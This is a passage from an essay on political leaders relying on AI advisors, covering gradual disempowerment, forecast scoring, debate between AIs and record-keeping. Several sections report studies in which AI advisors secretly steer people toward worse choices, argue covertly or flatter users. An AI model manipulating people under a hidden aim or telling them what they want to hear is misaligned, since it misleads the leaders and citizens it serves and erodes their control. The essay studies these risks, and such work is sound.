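Davidson still has a partial answer. Johnson ignored warnings largely to protect his own political position, and a warning that a leader is about to lose power herself would appeal to the same motive. However, relying on AI might help her before the next election, while the loss of control might come under her successor. One of the paper's authors suggests that some people would knowingly accept that bargain, staying rich and powerful for life and leaving the rest to their AI.

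The two sides also disagree about how much keeping humans in charge would slow a country down. If careful checking delays a country by three months once, its rivals gain a small lead that never grows. But if checking permanently slows its growth from 10% a year to 8%, a rival that started level and kept growing at 10% would be 44% larger after 20 years and two and a half times as large after 50. Kulveit's argument depends on something like the second case. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may be different for writing regulations than for fighting a war.

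Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In this scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies stop offering truthful AI, and eventually even their own staff don't have it. Nobody then gets the warning he was counting on. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because businesses need AI to be truthful wherever they can check its answers. The evidence on sycophancy supports at least the first step, since people rate agreeable answers more highly.

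In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that stories of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive while technology changes it. They include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. Real societies argue, organise and fight, sometimes over things they only expect to happen, so he expects conflict over AI well before people have lost their influence. He is probably right about jobs, because workers notice when they lose them. But the public, and even the minister, may not notice a ministry's habit of accepting an AI's first draft, so opposition to it would be hard to organise.

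### What private conversations reveal

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, later worked with two researchers at Anthropic to look for signs of the problem in everyday use. They had an AI classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on the company's consumer chatbot. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), calls a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to an AI counts only if it leads to one of these.

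A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to disempower someone. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might for example confirm a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% about society and culture, and less than 1% about software. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had actually acted on a false belief, and in 0.018%, that someone had acted against their own values. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following an AI may never go back and say so.

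Users gave higher approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowering the user. These conversations also made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why the share grew, and the kind of people who send ratings may have changed.

Some users were in a position close to the minister's. They repeatedly asked the AI what to say to a partner, sent its words almost unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, and one typical complaint was "it wasn't me". A minister who signs an AI's letter to a foreign government will seldom get such a clear sign that the words weren't hers.

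The study is still weak evidence about governments, in either direction. It covers consumer conversations, and its filter removed those that looked purely technical. AI advisors could also move from drafting to deciding without any single conversation going wrong. If every official in a ministry asked for three options on a border dispute and got the same three, the study would probably have counted each conversation as harmless.

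Sharma and colleagues suggest how the small cases could lead to the large one. They expect people to lose out first to teams of people and AI working together, and only later to AI working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their decisions no longer reflect what the people in them value, important work will drift away from human values while humans are still doing it.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

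In the discussion so far, the AI has had no purpose of its own. A company, a foreign government or a flaw in training could also give an advisor an aim that the leader doesn't know about.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025; final version in PNAS, September 2026) describes an experiment on this. The 233 participants faced ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI advisor for at least ten turns and rated them again. One group had a neutral advisor. A second group's advisor had secret instructions to promote one of the three worse options. It earned 100 points if the participant preferred that option, 50 if they preferred another worse one and none if they preferred the best. A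 third group's advisor had the same aim and was also given a set of established psychological tactics.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the two slanted advisors raised the odds that a participant would prefer a bad option about five- to eightfold. The share who did so rose by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions and 20 on emotional ones. Yet 87% and 79% of participants called the two slanted advisors helpful on financial decisions, compared with 98% for the neutral one. On emotional decisions, 86.5% called one of the slanted advisors helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. The psychological tactics didn't reliably add to the effect. Some participants noticed that the advisor might have a motive of its own.

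*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports another experiment, which seems to point the other way. Some of its 3,160 participants were given a chatbot for everyday use that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinions by 21 points.

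Differences between the experiments could explain their different results. Sabour's participants had asked for advice on the decision the AI was meant to influence, and few people have deep convictions about fitness trackers. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment could try to persuade people only when its subject came up, and they already had an opinion about it. The decisions in Sabour's study were also hypothetical, so people may have given in more easily than they would have with their own money.

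Kalla and his co-authors conclude that laboratory studies overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force a voter into an openly persuasive conversation. This is less reassuring about leaders, since a president who asks an AI what to do about a border dispute has started the conversation herself. If she knows little about the dispute, she is much like someone choosing a fitness tracker. If she asks about a war she has publicly defended, she is more like the people in the eight-week experiment, but more stubborn than they were.

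An aide who argues against the AI in a meeting may not be enough protection. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against professional canvassers and championship debaters, and the AI was reliably more persuasive. Its advantage seems to have come from producing more information faster. After practising against the AI, the experts could tie with it when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A leader in a hurry may therefore believe the AI because it has given her more facts than anyone has had time to check.

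An AI can gain people's trust by misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead, and a later correction could undo the effect. But an advisor can still mislead with accurate facts by choosing which ones to mention. The agent in the analyst trial also chose which facts to mention, though it did so honestly and on instruction.

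There is little sign of any of this so far outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence that AI was changing minds on a large scale and didn't find it. This is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic forecasts about voters. We can infer much less from it about slanted advice to a few hundred leaders and their staff, which would be hard to see from outside even if it worked.

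### Are AI advisors just another kind of biased expert?

Leaders have always had advisors with their own aims. Admirals want more ships, and scientists tend to think their field's dangers are the most urgent. A commenter on Rushing's essay expected AI advisors to be similar. The commenter argued that human technical experts are often biased, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but this "has not been deadly to democracies". The commenter made one exception, for a world so complicated that leaders can't follow the issues even with help from experts who disagree, and where doing the obvious thing would be catastrophic.

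Rushing replied that human experts have been harmless partly because each could influence only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves, such as asking whether a claim was true, what the expert stood to gain and who disagreed. An AI that summarises a leader's documents, briefs her staff and answers her questions would also do much of that thinking. The commenter accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such an AI on every question of strategy, but attributed this to the AI's competence rather than its persuasiveness.

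By the end they disagreed mainly about how capable AI will become, and how soon. The historical cases mostly support the commenter's view of advisors up to now. An official inquiry could work out what General Zeira had done wrong in 1973, and Obama could weigh Michael Morell's doubts about bin Laden against the CIA team leader's confidence. In both cases, people outside the original team could understand the question.

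Democracies have survived biased experts while they had other experts to check them, so their survival tells us little about what would happen without those checks. A leader who asks an AI about a tariff can still get a second opinion from an economist who understands the whole argument. She may not be able to do this for a cyberattack that unfolds in minutes, or for an AI-designed system for verifying compliance with a treaty. If she can't, she could only ask another AI, and would have to decide which one to believe without understanding the reasoning of either.

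### Warnings that leaders may ignore

Leaders could also lose control by listening to AI too little. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber considers the possibility that AI systems will start to design better AI systems, speeding up progress beyond anyone's control. He argues that trustworthy AI advisors would warn people if this danger were real. They might also help governments agree on what to do, since each would know that its rivals had received much the same warning from advisors with the same standards of evidence.

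Two governments are more likely to reach an agreement if their advisors describe the danger in the same way, so the correlation that makes five memos worth little would help here. But if the advisors share an error, both governments will make it, and neither will have a rival whose different opinion might have alerted it. Goldhaber himself lists several ways the plan could fail, including flattery, bias from companies that profit from building AI, and a gradual shift from advising leaders to replacing them.

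Leaders may ignore a warning about AI, because most of the conditions that were present when leaders have acted on estimates in the past would be missing. The warning would concern something vague and possibly years away, and it would contradict a policy that many governments have publicly adopted. A country could also lose a great deal by acting alone. Similarly, climate scientists have agreed on the main facts for decades, yet most governments still do less than they have promised.

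A leader would also have a defensible reason to dismiss an AI advisor's warnings. Suppose 5% of plans to give AI more responsibility would end in a serious loss of control, and the advisor warns about 90% of those plans but also about 10% of the safe ones. Only about 32% of the plans it warns about would be dangerous, so the leader would be right to call a warning a probable false alarm. She should still take any precaution whose burden is small compared with the loss, as Stalin should have done with his aircraft.

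The same leader could defer to AI too much on some decisions and too little on others. She has least reason to question it on routine matters, where she would hand over most decisions, and most reason to resist it when it advises slowing down a policy she has promised to voters. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't require leaders to trust AI about everything. They could ignore its warnings about the policies that matter most to them and still let it decide nearly everything else.

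## What makes a leader rely on advice as much as it deserves?

A general warning to trust AI more or less won't help a leader who relies on it too much for routine matters and too little for policies she has promised. She has to get better at telling good advice from bad, which is hard to achieve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in about 30% of trials, and it had been right in two-thirds of those. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 75% of trials instead of about 64%. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it, but didn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

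Four arrangements might do better: scoring forecasts, organising disagreement, changing the order in which the leader and the AI give their views, and keeping records.

### Keeping score

The usual measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

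In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts were too cautious, especially on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this by reading 75% as 90%, reading 90% as certainty, and making similar changes at the low end, which cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose the correction after seeing the outcomes, so it might help less with new forecasts.

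Some of the questions were easy. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against "apple-orange comparisons" between these analysts and the experts in earlier research. Still, a minister who received this unit's reports could have known how far to trust them. Most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, so they can't tell ministers how far to trust their reports.

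How much weight a leader should give advice also depends on her own accuracy. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on about 63,000 judgments from 1,894 national security officials at military colleges. When they were 90% sure a statement was true, it was true only 58% of the time. Those answers would earn an average Brier score of about 0.35, worse than saying 50% every time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. The officials were giving quick survey answers rather than making carefully considered decisions, but the results suggest a leader should score her own forecasts as well as her advisor's.

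### The prediction market that few analysts used

In 2010 American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Staff used points to bet on events, and the price of a bet served as the estimated probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and posed them to a prediction market. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and inferred the probabilities. The market's probabilities differed from the outcomes by an average of 0.302, and the inferred probabilities by 0.416.

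Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the five readers' own opinions had influenced what they inferred. Their personal forecasts, made before they read the reports, had been about as accurate as the market. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the market was better. The reports were so vague that on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 percentage points. Nobody can score a report that one expert reads as 20% and another as 70%, and a leader can interpret it however she likes.

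The market had little influence, regardless of its accuracy. Its funding ended in 2020, and one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited it. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 people who knew the agencies' forecasting projects.

| Obstacle | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
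| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was in charge of them | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The system was hard to use | 8% |
| People couldn't follow the method | 8% |

One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Another thought that middle managers would fear a record of their mistakes. These are opinions about what went wrong, and the interviewees may not be typical. If they are right, publishing an AI's scores won't be enough unless someone senior asks to see its forecasts.

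The interviewees wanted a senior "champion" who would ask about the market's forecasts. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the market's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, though one opponent expected such a rule to become a box-ticking exercise. A leader could adopt the same rule for an AI's forecasts. She could still reject them, but she or her staff would have to give a reason.

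### How long a record has to be

Suppose a president wants to know whether an AI forecasts better than her analysts, and the true gap in their Brier scores is 0.05. A gap of that size separates a forecaster who can correctly call events 70% or 30% likely (0.21) from one who can correctly call them 80% or 20% likely (0.16). Both answer the same questions, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from one question to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d at the usual 5% significance level, she needs this many resolved questions:

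n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

With s = 0.2 and d = 0.05, the answer is about 125. The variation, s, may well be larger. Mandel's figures for the American market and the intelligence reports imply that it was about 0.31, which raises the answer to about 300.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed if s = 0.2 | Questions needed if s = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 75 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 300 |
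| 0.02 | 785 | 1,890 |

A president who makes four major decisions about war and peace a year would take 31 years to make 125. Even Eisenhower had only 18 practice weather forecasts before D-Day. Answers to questions about the same crisis also tend to be right or wrong together. If 125 questions came from 25 crises, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each crisis, they would provide only as much evidence as about 42 independent questions.

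A leader therefore can't build an advisor's track record from strategic decisions. Someone has to score the advisor on many smaller questions, such as whether a rival will call up reservists by June, and assume that the skill carries over. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes a forecasting tournament that scored 199 events in two years, in which forecasters' skill was surprisingly consistent over time. This is evidence that skill carries over to similar questions, but not that it carries over to a ten-year policy towards a rival.

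A leader could learn fairly quickly that an AI forecasts much better than she does, since a gap of 0.10 takes 31 to 75 questions to detect. She would struggle to tell which of two good advisors is better, and the AI's maker might replace it before 300 questions had resolved.

### Advisors who disagree

For a decision with no useful record, a leader can at least hear the opposing case. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed *multiple advocacy*, in which advisors who really disagree argue in front of the president, who listens like a magistrate and then decides. A neutral official makes sure the weaker side has enough staff, information and access to compete. George thought this would work only if the president took part and there was enough time to debate properly. Betts doubted there would be enough time.

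A *devil's advocate*, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, takes less organising. But people in this role can struggle to argue for what they don't believe, and their objections may be superficial, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). Colleagues can also dismiss the objections as part of the job. Israeli military intelligence had a unit for this purpose and still misjudged Hamas in 2023. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) criticises intelligence agencies for adopting analytic techniques on the word of respected insiders, without systematically testing whether they work.

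An AI can argue fluently for any position and has no colleagues to offend. It could also serve as a research staff for the weaker side in George's scheme. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI that follows a group's discussion and presents an alternative when the members seem to be converging. The AI is meant to improve the discussion, and the members still make the judgment.

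#### Two AIs, one on each side

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. Each person gave an initial answer, then questioned either two AIs arguing opposite sides or one AI arguing a single side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two AIs and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. The advantage of using two AIs was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for sceptics.

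The single AI was a weak comparison for debate because the researchers had it argue for the truth only about half the time. Their results imply that people ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when it argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people had responded the same way to a more reliable AI, they would have done better with it than with the debate as long as it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when a leader can't tell how accurate or biased her advisor is.

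*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on unfamiliar scientific topics. People who read a debate improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though more than four in ten still chose the wrong answer. Those who heard from one AI didn't improve. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged the debates, so a busy leader can't safely leave the judging to a weaker AI. Both AIs in each debate were also copies of the same model, so any fact the model had missed would have been missing from both sides.

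#### One AI that dissents

In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 348 people made predictions about strangers with advice from one or more AIs, each right 70% of the time. Three AIs improved accuracy more than one did on two of the three tasks, by three or four percentage points. Five AIs helped no more than three, and when the five split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve people's answers.

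People were less likely to follow the majority of three AIs when one dissented, whether the majority was right or wrong. On one task, they judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When their answer was right and all three AIs contradicted it, they kept it 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI agreed with them. When their answer was wrong, they switched to the right one 90% of the time if all three AIs contradicted them, but only 46% of the time if one agreed with them. Similarly, a second model that disagrees with the first could help a president avoid a bad recommendation, but it could also give her an excuse to reject a good one.

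### Who should speak first?

A leader can also write down her own estimate, with her reasons, before she sees the AI's. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so answering first didn't make them better at judging its advice.

Making a judgment before seeing the advice doesn't prevent deference. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave their own assessment first and then moved roughly halfway towards the AI's, even when this made their answer worse. Helping people think through the advice may work better. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection on an AI's explanations reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

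Some economists would let AI make many decisions without a person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts with help from an AI that gave the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it, but they were too sure of their own information. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with its probabilities. Combining people's own estimates with the AI's would have added almost nothing.

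Deferring to the AI whenever it is confident suits fact-checking, where the researchers could confirm that its probabilities were reliable. A president can't be sure that its probabilities about a long war are reliable. She would also gradually lose real authority, because she would be handing over every question on which the AI was confident.

A first estimate, written down before the leader sees the AI's advice, is still useful as a record. Her staff can use it to calculate how much weight she gave the advice, and later to compare her score with the AI's on the same question. Leaders so rarely write one down that even a few dozen would be informative.

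A leader could combine these steps by recording her estimate, having the AI argue both sides, and then asking for its probability. She needs the probability because two equally long arguments can make a 95% chance look like an even one. Researchers have tested parts of this routine on volunteers, but not the whole routine. Everyone in the debate experiments stated a view first, so we can't tell from them whether doing so first helped. The sessions run by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes each. That is very little time for a decision about war, but a leader who makes 50 decisions a day would need about nine hours.

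### Records and responsibility

If an office keeps every prompt and answer, colleagues can see how a leader obtained an AI's support. In the earlier example of an AI that endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, the cabinet learned almost nothing from one endorsement picked from ten tries. With the full log, it could judge the plan much better, because a good plan should get about nine endorsements, and a plan that gets only three is almost certainly bad.

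Bryson thinks leaders should set an example by saying where their information came from. When she shows an AI-generated image in a talk, she puts the prompt and the name of the system on the slide. She doesn't think anyone can easily monitor whether leaders use AI well, and puts more faith in institutions that hold them to account. Two House Democrats are trying to hold Trump to account in this way by demanding his chatbot records.

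A record should also show who decided. A briefing could list which judgments a person made, which an AI proposed, who checked them and who made the final choice. Staff would have to note this as they worked, because few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices afterwards.

The evidence for these practices is indirect. People make fewer automation-bias errors when they must answer for their accuracy, but responsibility can also make them reject good advice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, one participant who predicted whether defendants would reoffend said he or she couldn't let the AI take responsibility. Participants who had made a mistake accepted a single AI's correction 36% of the time on that task, compared with 59% when guessing incomes. The tasks differed in other ways, so responsibility may explain only part of the gap.

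Being on the record can also make advisors timid. Mandel suggests that pressure to answer for their work might explain why the Canadian analysts were most cautious on the most important questions. Leaders can also avoid the record. After Richard Nixon's secret tapes helped end his presidency, his successors largely stopped taping their conversations. A president who expects her opponents to read her prompts could use a private phone or have a friend ask for her. She would be most tempted to hide the questions where an honest answer might help her most, such as whether her war is failing. The official log would then look complete but contain only safe questions.

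An agency can reduce analysts' fear by scoring whole teams or AI systems instead of individuals. The law could seal a president's log until she leaves office. She might then ask more honestly, but her cabinet couldn't learn from the log that she had asked ten times.
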